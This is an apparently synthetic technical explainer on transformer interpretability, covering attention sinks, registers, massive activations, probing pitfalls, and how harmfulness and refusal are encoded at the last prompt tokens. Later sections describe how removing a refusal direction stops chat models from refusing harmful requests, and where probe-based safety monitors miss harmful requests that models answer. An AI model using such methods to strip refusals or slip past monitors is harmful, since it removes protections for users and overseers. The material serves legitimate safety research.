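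Zhang and colleagues then tried to break the mechanism by compressing the model to half its size with three methods, only one of which was designed to preserve the simple, low-rank structure in the weights that produces the sinks. All three compressed models did about equally well on exam questions when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the model with preserved sinks did better than the other two, one of which didn't benefit from the examples at all. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart. However, compression changes weights throughout the model, so the methods may have preserved or destroyed many things besides the sinks.

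### When a tag seems to contain the truth

*Attention Sinks* also reports that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. Unlike the separator in the toy task, a period at the end of a statement can attend to the whole statement, so its value vector could differ between true and false statements. The period would then both store this result and pass it to later tokens that attend to it.

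A probe for truth could succeed because the sink stores information about truth, but it could also succeed because tokens attend to the sink by different amounts. A token $i$ that attends to sink $s$ receives the tag $a_{is}v_s$, which varies with the weight $a_{is}$ even if $v_s$ is constant. Suppose that $v_s$ is (0, 10) for every statement, and that tokens place 0.9 of their attention on the sink after a true statement and 0.6 after a false one. The tags are then (0, 9) and (0, 6), and a probe can separate them perfectly even though the sink holds no information about truth.

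*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) flags made-up answers with a classifier whose only input is how much attention the strongest sinks receive, not their value vectors. So before claiming that a period stores whether a statement is true, one would have to probe its value vector directly. To show that the model uses this information, one would also have to swap the value vector between a true and a false statement and check whether later judgements change with it.

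### The constant and variable parts of a comma

A comma can serve as a rest position, as storage or as a boundary marker, depending on which part of its state the model uses. As with registers, the state at a comma in sentence $x$ is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average state across commas and $\delta(x)$ is this sentence's deviation from that average. The model can mark a boundary using $\mu$ alone, but it needs $\delta(x)$ to store information about the sentence. The comma is a rest position for any attention head whose value matrix removes nearly all of both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$.

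The punctuation studies mostly tested different parts. Tigges and colleagues replaced commas with the average comma, which removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps $\mu$. The damage is evidence of storage, but this method would miss a boundary function even if every comma had one. The separator in the toy task of Zhang and colleagues consists only of $\mu$, so its success is evidence of boundary marking. Chauhan and colleagues removed both parts when they zeroed the periods, and isolated $\delta(x)$ only in their swap experiment.

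Researchers have to check each head separately for resting, by comparing the lengths of its value vectors, as Fesser and colleagues did in image models. The two heads that Tigges and colleagues plotted probably read from the comma after "John hates parties", but other heads in the same layer may rest on it.

Results for commas in general also don't show what a particular comma does. Tigges and colleagues didn't select commas that end a sentiment phrase, so the 18-point drop in accuracy is an average over very different cases. A comma between two clauses may hold the sentiment of the first, while a comma in a list of actors' names holds none.

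## Dimensions of the hidden state with more than one function

A comma's hidden state can mark a boundary through its constant part and store sentiment through its variable part. Even a single dimension of a hidden state can have several functions, because many heads and feed-forward blocks use it. A large value in one dimension can also change all the others through the normalisation before each head and block.

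### Massive activations

In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a language model whose hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, the four largest values had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call such values massive activations. Their loose definition requires a magnitude that is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

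In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer and then stay nearly constant until the last few layers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) mentions that massive activations in Google's Gemma 3 can exceed the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, which makes calculations fail.

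A different dimension may determine which tokens develop massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced them to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward block. When that channel's value is high enough (or low enough, depending on the model), the block's output contains massive activations.

### From a large value to a large share of attention

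Before a head computes keys and values, LLaMA2 rescales each hidden state $x$ with RMSNorm, a simpler relative of layer normalisation:

$$y_d = \lambda_d\,\frac{x_d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_m x_m^2}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\lambda_d$ is a learned scale for dimension $d$. The two largest massive activations in LLaMA2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the denominator is about 46. Before scaling by $\lambda_d$, the two values become 55 and −32.5, while a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The normalized vector is close to one with only two non-zero coordinates, whatever the token is. The key computed from it is therefore nearly the same for every input, and a head can learn queries that match it.

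In GPT-2, the learned query bias $b_Q$ provides such a match. Its contribution to the attention score is a sum over dimensions:

$$b_Q \cdot (xW_K) = \sum_d x_d\, g_d, \qquad g_d = b_Q \cdot W_K[d]$$

where $W_K[d]$ holds the key weights for dimension $d$. The three coordinates through which Ran-Milo and colleagues weakened GPT-2's sink are dimensions 138, 378 and 447. In each of them, the first position's signal lies more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, and $g_d$ tends to be large too. Dimension 447 has the largest value, about 3,000, which normalisation reduces roughly a hundredfold. From layer 4 to layer 11, raising the normalised value slightly increases attention to the first token in 99.9% of heads and positions.

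The value matrix uses the same dimensions, so the value vector is nearly constant as well. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Sun and colleagues split the attention output of LLaMA2-7B into two parts, one from "Summer" and the first period, and the other from all remaining tokens. The first part was almost identical at every receiving token, and it looked much the same for other prompts.

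Dimension 1415 therefore has two functions. Its contribution to the key attracts attention to the token, and its contribution to the value vector helps determine what the token passes on. Overwriting the dimension in the hidden state disturbs both functions, whereas changing only its key weights affects only the first.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues tested whether the models need these values by replacing them with either zero or their average over 100 texts, only in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and zero-shot accuracy is the average over five sets of questions.

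| Model and replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Perplexity on C4 | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unmodified | 5.47 | 7.85 | 68.95% |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unmodified | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.94% |
| Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 71.92% |

LLaMA2-7B collapses when four particular values in its hidden state are set to zero, but zeroing four values near the median did no harm. This is an unusually clear case of presence dependence, because the model needs those four values but it hardly matters whether they come from the current text. LLaMA2-7B is now mainly of historical interest.

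Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations are fixed bias terms. They trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value vector in each head, and it performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations. This supports their conclusion, but it doesn't show that the tokens with massive activations contain no information, because replacing those activations with their means left thousands of other dimensions at the same tokens unchanged.

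### Dimensions that rescale the others

Zeroing a massive activation also rescales every other dimension of the token, because it shrinks the denominator in RMSNorm. If the other dimensions of LLaMA2-7B's first token have a root mean square of 0.5, zeroing the two massive activations makes those other dimensions more than 90 times as large after normalisation. Part of the collapse may come from this amplification.

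Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use large values for this kind of rescaling. They study what they call residual sinks, which are fixed dimensions with large values at nearly all tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a few. Suppose a hidden state has 99 coordinates of 1 and one outlier, and the learned scale is 0.004 for the outlier and 1 for the rest:

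| Outlier before normalisation | Other coordinates afterwards | Outlier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The outlier sets the scale of the other coordinates and adds almost nothing itself. The learned scale of 0.004 is realistic, since Qiu and colleagues found it for dimension 304 of a model with 24.6 billion parameters, where most dimensions had a scale near 1. Similarly, a resting sink reduces the weights of other tokens in the softmax, while its own small value vector adds little.

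They tested the idea by training models with 2 billion parameters. Limiting all hidden-state values to at most 100 made training fail, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Replacing normalisation with a function that treats each dimension separately reduced the largest value from 6,000 to 73, but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216. These results fit the rescaling account, though the changes could also have harmed training in other ways.

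The better evidence comes from giving the model another way to rescale. In a model whose attention heads already had learned gates, adding a gate after each normalisation reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly, by 0.006. If the large values had mainly stored information, there would be little reason to expect a gate to shrink them. Qiu and colleagues leave open why rescaling helps training.

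Their account complements the bias account, because the same dimension can serve both functions. In Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 has a massive activation at the first token and a consistently large value at most other tokens. Sun and colleagues had found no overlap between the two kinds of dimension in LLaMA2, so whether one dimension serves both functions depends on the model. OpenAI's open models, whose heads have a learned bias in the softmax, show no massive activations but still have residual sinks, so the learned bias evidently replaces only the function of the massive activations.

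### How a shared dimension distorts similarity

One large shared coordinate can push the cosine similarity of two vectors close to 1, however much they differ elsewhere. Take $u = (100, 1)$ and $v = (100, -1)$, which agree in the first coordinate and are opposite in the second:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{100 \times 100 + 1 \times (-1)}{100^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9998$$

If the sign of the second coordinate shows whether a picture contains a dog, the two vectors encode opposite answers but look nearly identical. A linear probe can still tell them apart by giving the first coordinate a weight of zero and using the sign of the second.

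More generally, suppose two vectors share a part of length $m$, and their remaining parts have length $r$ and a cosine similarity of $c$ with each other. If the remaining parts are perpendicular to the shared one, then

$$\cos = \frac{m^2 + r^2 c}{m^2 + r^2}$$

With $m = 100$ and $r = 1$, the cosine similarity lies between 0.9998 and 1 for every possible $c$. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that a few dimensions with high variance and means far from zero dominate cosine similarity in trained language models.

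A large component shared across inputs can also make a list of top features look independent of the input. After disrupting the registers of a small DINOv2 model, Varma and colleagues found the same top five features for every image and concluded that these features represent nothing specific to an image. They may be right about those five, but weaker features could still contain image-specific information.

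### Do high-norm tokens depend on the image?

This problem led to a disagreement about DINOv2-G. Darcet and colleagues concluded from their probes that the model's high-norm patches store information about the whole image.

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) inferred nearly the opposite about the same model, that its high-norm patches contain essentially no information about the input. They based this on the angles between high-norm patches from 500 photographs. The average angle between patches in the same image was 3.1 degrees. When they averaged each image's high-norm patches, the angle between the averages of different images was 5.5 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.995.

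Wang and colleagues also predicted the shared direction without using any images. Multiplying a vector repeatedly by the same matrix turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. They approximated each layer by a matrix, multiplied these matrices together, and computed the direction towards which the product tends to turn vectors. From about layer 20 onwards, the predicted direction was very close to that of the real high-norm patches. This is good evidence that the dominant direction comes from the model's weights, but it doesn't rule out smaller, image-specific differences around that direction.

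The reported angles suggest that high-norm patches differ between images. If the image made no difference, high-norm patches from different images would be as similar as those from the same image, and averaging would make them even more similar. The angle between images should then have been at most about 3.1 degrees, but it was 5.5.

Lappe and Giese explained how both measurements could be right. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-G with registers, one register always had by far the highest norm, and its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989. By the formula above, a shared part 30 times as long as the remaining parts would give this value even if the remaining parts were completely unrelated ($c = 0$). When they plotted the register's largest dimensions, a few extreme ones dominated the vector.

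Layer normalisation then shrank these dimensions before attention used them. The shrinking must come mainly from the learned scale of each dimension, as in the models of Qiu and colleagues, because dividing a vector by its overall size leaves the proportions between dimensions the same. If the learned scale is 0.01 for the first coordinate of $u$ and $v$ and 1 for the second, the vectors become proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine similarity drops from 0.9998 to 0. The key and value matrices can reduce a dominant dimension further.

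This removes the objection to Darcet and colleagues, but it isn't independent evidence of image information. Lappe and Giese plotted averages over images, which show that the constant dimensions shrink but don't show that the others vary from image to image. The probes are still the best evidence that they do.

In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) predicted an image's average colour from all of its DINOv2 patches. Adding the registers raised the share of variance explained from 57.3% to 66.3%, while adding shuffled registers gave no average gain. They also trained a network to reconstruct images from patches and registers. When they kept the patches fixed and inserted registers from a recoloured copy of the image, the reconstruction's average colour moved about halfway towards that of the copy. Registers therefore carry usable information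 about appearance, but this experiment doesn't show whether DINOv2 itself uses that information, because it tests a newly trained decoder.

DINOv2 appears not to need the information for ImageNet classification. Sun and colleagues replaced all four registers with their means after every layer, in all four model sizes. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and in the giant model it stayed at 87.0%. This extends the result of Parodi and colleagues to the large and giant models, at least for classification. Because ImageNet accuracy only measures whether the model identifies the object in the picture, it could easily miss a loss of information about colour or lighting.

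Registers with constant contents can still contribute differently to each image, because the giant model's attention to them varies. Constant contents are therefore compatible with Lappe and Giese's finding that registers dominate the giant model's output. Fixing the registers at their means and repeating Lappe and Giese's comparison of outputs would show how much of the variation comes from attention alone.

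Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, show that a high raw similarity can still be useful. In SigLIP, the inputs to a feed-forward layer had an average cosine similarity between images of 0.89 at outlier tokens and 0.26 at normal tokens. Because outlier tokens have this large shared part, they could be replaced with precomputed ones from other images, which made it easier to store activations with fewer bits.

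### What to remove before comparing vectors

The right preparation depends on the question:

| Question | Preparation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the raw vectors share a dominant direction? | None | Hides small differences |
| How does one token's state differ between inputs? | Subtract its average over many inputs | Dimensions with high variance still dominate |
| Do the smaller dimensions differ too? | Also divide each dimension by its standard deviation | Gives noise as much weight as information |
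| How similar are the vectors apart from a few dimensions? | Remove those dimensions | Discards any information they hold |
| What can a particular head receive? | Apply the model's normalisation, including the learned scale, then the head's key or value matrix | Says nothing about other heads or later use |

Centring often doesn't stop a few dimensions from dominating the variance, because values that are nearly constant relative to their own size can still vary far more than all the others. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations have standard deviations of 141 and 83 across texts. If each of the other 4,094 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.5, those two still account for 96% of the total variance after centring.

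The choice of which average to subtract also matters. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) subtracts the average patch of each image, which shows how patches within an image differ. This would also remove any information about the image that all its patches share, so it would be a poor way to settle the dispute about DINOv2. Centring two vectors on their own average is even worse, because the results always point in opposite directions.

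A low similarity after standardising doesn't prove that a token contains information either. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that standardised vectors with many dimensions tend to have cosine similarities near zero, and random noise would give the same result. A better test uses two altered views of each image. If a register's standardised states are more similar for two views of the same image than for views of different images, the register contains some information about the image.

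## The last tokens of a prompt: judging the request and choosing the reply

A chat prompt normally ends in template tokens, and researchers who study how chat models handle harmful requests usually read the model's activations at the last one. It is the only position that can attend to the whole prompt, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the final hidden state there.

The last token of a prompt marks whose turn it is, but it also holds information about the request and the beginnings of a decision about how to reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models' safety decisions rely too heavily on the information that collects in such template tokens.

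*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reads a refusal score from the model's state at the last prompt token, but a probe on the same state could also identify which of ten categories of harm a request belonged to. The probe's AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.497 with shuffled labels. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The AUROC was already 0.903 at the model's first block, which suggests that the probe relied largely on the request's vocabulary.

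The hidden state can also contain information about the coming decision that the words alone don't provide. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe predicted whether a model would decline a question or make up an answer, and it beat a classifier that used only the words by 7.4 percentage points. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, the hidden state added at most about 3 points.

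### When two probes are the same probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for harmful requests and collects 1,000 examples from a well-behaved model:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 490 | 10 |
| Harmless request | 10 | 490 |

In 980 of the 1,000 examples, the model either refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. A probe that detects only the coming refusal would therefore classify requests as harmful or harmless with 98% accuracy, which would look like excellent evidence that the hidden state encodes harmfulness.

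The same thing happens to directions computed from averages. Let $h$ be +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, let $r$ be +1 for refusals and −1 for answers, and suppose the hidden state is $x = h\,a + r\,b$ plus noise, where $a$ and $b$ are two different directions. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives $d_h$, and doing the same for answers and refusals gives $d_r$:

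$$d_h = 2(a + \rho\, b), \qquad d_r = 2(\rho\, a + b)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two labels, which is 0.96 in the table. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity of $d_h$ and $d_r$ is $2\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, or 0.999. The researcher finds nearly the same direction twice, even though the model encodes harm and refusal along perpendicular directions. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Even if a quarter of the examples lay off the diagonal, the cosine similarity would still be 0.8.

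Putting equal numbers of examples in all four cells removes the correlation between harmfulness and refusal. Each average then isolates its own direction, and a probe that detects only refusal scores 50% on harmfulness. An easier alternative is to train the probe on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then test it on the other two cells. A harmfulness probe should get every test example right, while a refusal probe should get every one wrong.

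Those cells are hard to fill, because harmless requests that a model refuses tend to contain alarming words. Requests that a model refuses for lack of knowledge are another source of harmless examples. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) built 213 matched sets of four prompts, pairing both types of refusal with controls, and compared six models' states at the final prompt token. In every layer, the controls resembled each other more than the two types of refused prompt resembled each other, so shared prompt templates can't explain a refusal direction common to both types.

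Many studies still compare only harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from the last-token states of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, drawn from two different datasets. Such datasets also differ in wording. In an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace report that harm directions in Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, had an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned what harm is. When they reworded the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

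### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and others reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. They found it by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at a template token after the request. As Chua, Wu and colleagues summarise in *HARC* (2026), adding this direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops them from refusing harmful ones. Arditi and others also selected the direction by its effect on behaviour, which *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats as a higher standard than a good statistical fit.

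This was strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but it didn't show what the direction represents. Adding the direction to the hidden state should produce a refusal whether it represents "this request is harmful" or "refuse". Many researchers still used the direction to measure harmfulness.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. Both positions can attend to the entire instruction, and only template tokens lie between them.

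They sorted plainly worded requests into the four cells and used the diagonal cells to define two clusters at each position. The next step was to see which cluster the off-diagonal requests were closer to, for instance with

$$S(x) = \cos(x,\, c_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x,\, c_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where each $c$ stands for a cluster. Taking a difference is sensible here, because all states at a template token may share a constant part that pushes both similarities towards 1. The table shows which cluster each group should resemble, and which it did.

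| Group | If the position encodes harmfulness | If it encodes refusal | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The states thus grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and the three tokens before them. When they averaged over the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only position where both the harmful instructions the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused grouped by harmfulness in all three models. Since instructions often end in a full stop or question mark, this may be another case of a model storing a result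 at punctuation.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a second explanation for the clustering at the last template token. The states there might still reflect whether the model classifies a request as harmful, if the model misclassifies the off-diagonal requests. It would then answer a harmful request because it had classified that request as harmless.

### What steering adds

Researchers can test this explanation with steering, by changing the hidden state and measuring the effect. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the directions by refusals alone.

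Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and producing a refusal word lead to different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No". For harmful requests, they report that reversing the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

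The clustering shows only that a state correlates with harmfulness or refusal, but the steering shows that later layers respond differently to the two directions. The steering is also evidence against the misjudgement explanation, because adding the refusal direction should have produced "Certainly" if that direction encoded a judgement that the request is harmful.

The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction, because a mere push towards refusing would have favoured "No". Zhao and colleagues describe the refusal direction as triggering words that mean refusal, and "No" is such a word. The direction could therefore have changed the judgement but hidden the change by making "No" more likely. Asking the model to answer with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" would remove this problem.

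Steering shows that the model can act on the harmfulness direction, but not that the model normally reads the judgement from the last instruction token.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) later tried to repeat the judgement test, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the change and compared it with a random direction. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

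### Is the split by position clean?

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between their two directions in Llama 2. This alone is weak evidence that the directions represent two separate concepts, because a model could encode one concept along different directions at different positions.

In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions came from the instruction token, the similarity was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson calls this result "close to tautological" because the two directions were computed from overlapping sets of examples. But if almost the same contrast gives 0.977 within one position, much of the drop to 0.16 may come from the change of position.

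Chua and colleagues have the same difficulty, because they computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and varied only the position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. Across five model families, the directions were most clearly separated in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. The Qwen result is hard to interpret, because the paper also reports similarities of only 0.05 to 0.17 between the two directions across most of that model's layers.

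Their directions from reply tokens are better evidence. They computed the refusal direction by contrasting refusals with harmful answers, so the requests were harmful in both groups. In late layers of Llama, this direction aligned with the refusal direction from the prompt and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. In Qwen, the matching directions had similarities of only about 0.3.

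Low similarity at the last template tokens can also be misleading because the states there vary in so few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the template token where four models commit to a reply, compared with more than 33 at ordinary words in the three models with a reported comparison.

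In OLMo-3-7B, the directions for refusing and for moral disapproval had a cosine similarity of 0.10 at this token. In 15 dimensions, nearly three in ten random pairs of directions have a similarity between −0.10 and 0.10, so the two directions could be unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low value as active separation, but the result doesn't require a mechanism that keeps them apart.

### Other languages

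Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others, so testing them in many languages yields many examples for the "harmful but answered" cell. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, but only 43.9% in languages with little, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

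Aziz and colleagues used the well-resourced languages to compute a harmfulness direction at the final token. In most of the 23 languages, including several in which the model seldom refused, it separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85. If the direction had shown only whether the model would refuse, the rates above would give an AUROC of $0.5 + (0.439 - 0.098)/2$, or about 0.67. So the final token contains more than the decision whether to refuse, and information about harmfulness remains there after the template begins.

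It's less clear whether the extra information is recognition of harm or a weak tendency to refuse, since both would fit the results. The direction comes from the diagonal, and removing it greatly reduces refusals, so Arditi and others would have called it a refusal direction. Harmful requests may raise a graded tendency to refuse that is too weak in some languages to produce a refusal. Aziz and colleagues did find lower scores for harmful requests in those languages, and adding more of the direction restored many refusals.

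Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated the harm and refusal labels more fully in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They found a harm direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal direction by comparing refused and answered generations at the point of the verdict. At layer 11, the English harm direction had a similarity of about 0.90 with the harm directions for five Indian languages. The harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity across languages of at most 0.10 in every layer.

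Adding the harm direction at every generation step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13%. The refusal direction worked in at most one of five trials, although it had readily produced refusals in Zhao and colleagues' models. Five trials are too few to decide much, but they don't support the idea that a refusal direction found from correlations will also control refusal in a new model.

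The later work gives stronger support for distinguishing harmfulness from refusal than for assigning each to its own token. Evidence on languages with little training text is still limited. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), an earlier claim that refusal directions are universal rested on 14 languages, only one of which was clearly low-resource.

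### Monitors that read the last token

A probe on hidden states takes little compute, which makes it attractive as a monitor for harmful requests. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) proposes a small classifier on final-layer states as a guardrail. The model doesn't have to use the information that such a monitor decodes, but the information has to remain decodable when the model is about to behave badly.

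In the table of 1,000 requests, a refusal detector used as a harm monitor would be 98% accurate and still miss all ten harmful requests that the model answers. The monitor could add protection only on those ten, because the model already refuses the other 490 harmful requests. The detector would also flag the ten harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Developers should therefore report a monitor's accuracy separately for each of the four cells.

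Reading the last instruction token may avoid this failure. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard from the harmfulness clusters and compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On one set of harmful requests that Qwen2 had not refused, they report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and overall the two were comparable. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on such a set, so the result matters only if Latent Guard also raises few false alarms. They do report that it was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused.

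A monitor can also rank requests correctly but flag none of them. Suppose harmful requests in English score 5, harmless ones score 1, and the threshold is 3. If the scores in another language are 2.5 and 0, the AUROC is still perfect, but no harmful request reaches the threshold. Aziz and colleagues found such shifts, especially in Qwen and Llama. Recalibrating with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the new language often improved the classification.

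If a model refuses less often in some setting, its refusal rate doesn't show whether it fails to recognise harm or recognises it but doesn't refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that these failures need different fixes. The paper tried to tell them apart with a probe trained on other prompts, but the result didn't hold up and the paper withdrew it.

Reasoning models are also harder to interpret because the last prompt token no longer comes right before the answer. In Sarvam-30B, adding the harm direction in a single forward pass made refusal words more likely for a few layers, but the effect disappeared by the output. Reblitz-Richardson's small tests on GPT-OSS also suggest that the model's decision isn't final when the reasoning begins. A monitor for such models should keep running after the prompt ends. Chua and colleagues found that reply tokens can reveal harmful content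 even when the prompt's states gave no sign of it, although by then the model has begun to write it.

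## Experiments that separate the functions

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal with a task on which the two directions led to different answers. The same strategy works for other tokens with several functions. Researchers can apply it to an existing model or rebuild the model so that each function has its own token or channel.

### Four claims and their tests

| Claim about a token | Intervention | Result if the claim is true | Rival explanation this rules out |
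|---|---|---|---|
| A head rests on it | Zero its value vector in that head and keep the attention weights fixed | Little changes | The token sends an update that later layers need |
| It stores a result | Insert its value vectors from an input with a different result | The output changes to fit the inserted result | The model needs only a typical state there |
| A classifier reads the label from it | Give it an average state after the last layer | Every input gets the same label, and the other tokens' final states stay the same | The damage comes from other tokens that attend to it |
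| It marks a boundary | Insert the same marker's state from another input, then move the marker | The swap does no harm, and the segments shift with the marker | It stores the content of its segment |

A token can have different functions in different heads, so the tests have to target particular heads and layers. They also have to use plausible replacement states and inputs on which the rival explanations predict different results.

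If zeroing a token's value vector changes little, that alone doesn't show that a head uses the token as an attention sink, because the same would happen if the token got no attention. One should also block attention to the token and check that this does damage.

Zeroing a class token after every layer can also damage the patches, as it did in the small DINOv2 model without registers. Replacing the token with an average state only after the last layer would test the label readout alone. Changing only the value vectors that the patches receive from the class token would test what the token does for the patches.

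### Control tasks for probes

Probes help researchers decide where to intervene, since a token can't store a result that its state doesn't contain, but they can't establish any of the four claims. A control task measures how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself.

Suppose a probe on the comma after a clause predicts the clause's sentiment with 88% accuracy. In a control task, the researcher randomly labels every word in the vocabulary plus or minus, then trains the same kind of probe to predict the label of the word before the comma. Because the labels follow no rule, this control probe can succeed only if the comma's state identifies the word and the probe memorises each word's label. If the control probe reaches 85%, the sentiment probe may have memorised that "superb" is positive and "dull" is negative. If it reaches only 55%, the comma's state probably encodes sentiment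 in a form that is easy to read.

Researchers call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which is 3 points in one case and 33 in the other. The control labels have to recur across inputs, because if every review had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen reviews, and even a probe that memorised a lot would look selective.

Even a highly selective probe can find information that the model doesn't need, like the class information in the registers that Parodi and colleagues tested.

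### Cutting one attention link

Replacing a token's state affects every position that attends to it. An attention knockout is narrower because it cuts only the link from one position to another. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses knockouts to test which heads connect a cultural identity in an answer option to an item mentioned earlier. The study sets that link's attention score to minus infinity, so the softmax gives the link zero weight and redistributes its weight to other tokens. As a control, the study cuts the same kind of link for an identity that isn't associated with the item, which shouldn't weaken the association.

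The redistribution can change the result a lot. Let $a$ be the weight of the link, $v$ the value vector it delivers, and $m$ the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their rescaled attention. Then

$$o = a\,v + (1-a)\,m, \qquad o_{\text{deleted}} = (1-a)\,m, \qquad o_{\text{blocked}} = m$$

Deleting the weight after the softmax changes the output by $-a\,v$, while blocking the link before the softmax changes it by $a(m - v)$. With $a = 0.9$ and one-dimensional values with $m = 1$, the outputs are:

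| Value $v$ | Normal output | Weight deleted | Link blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

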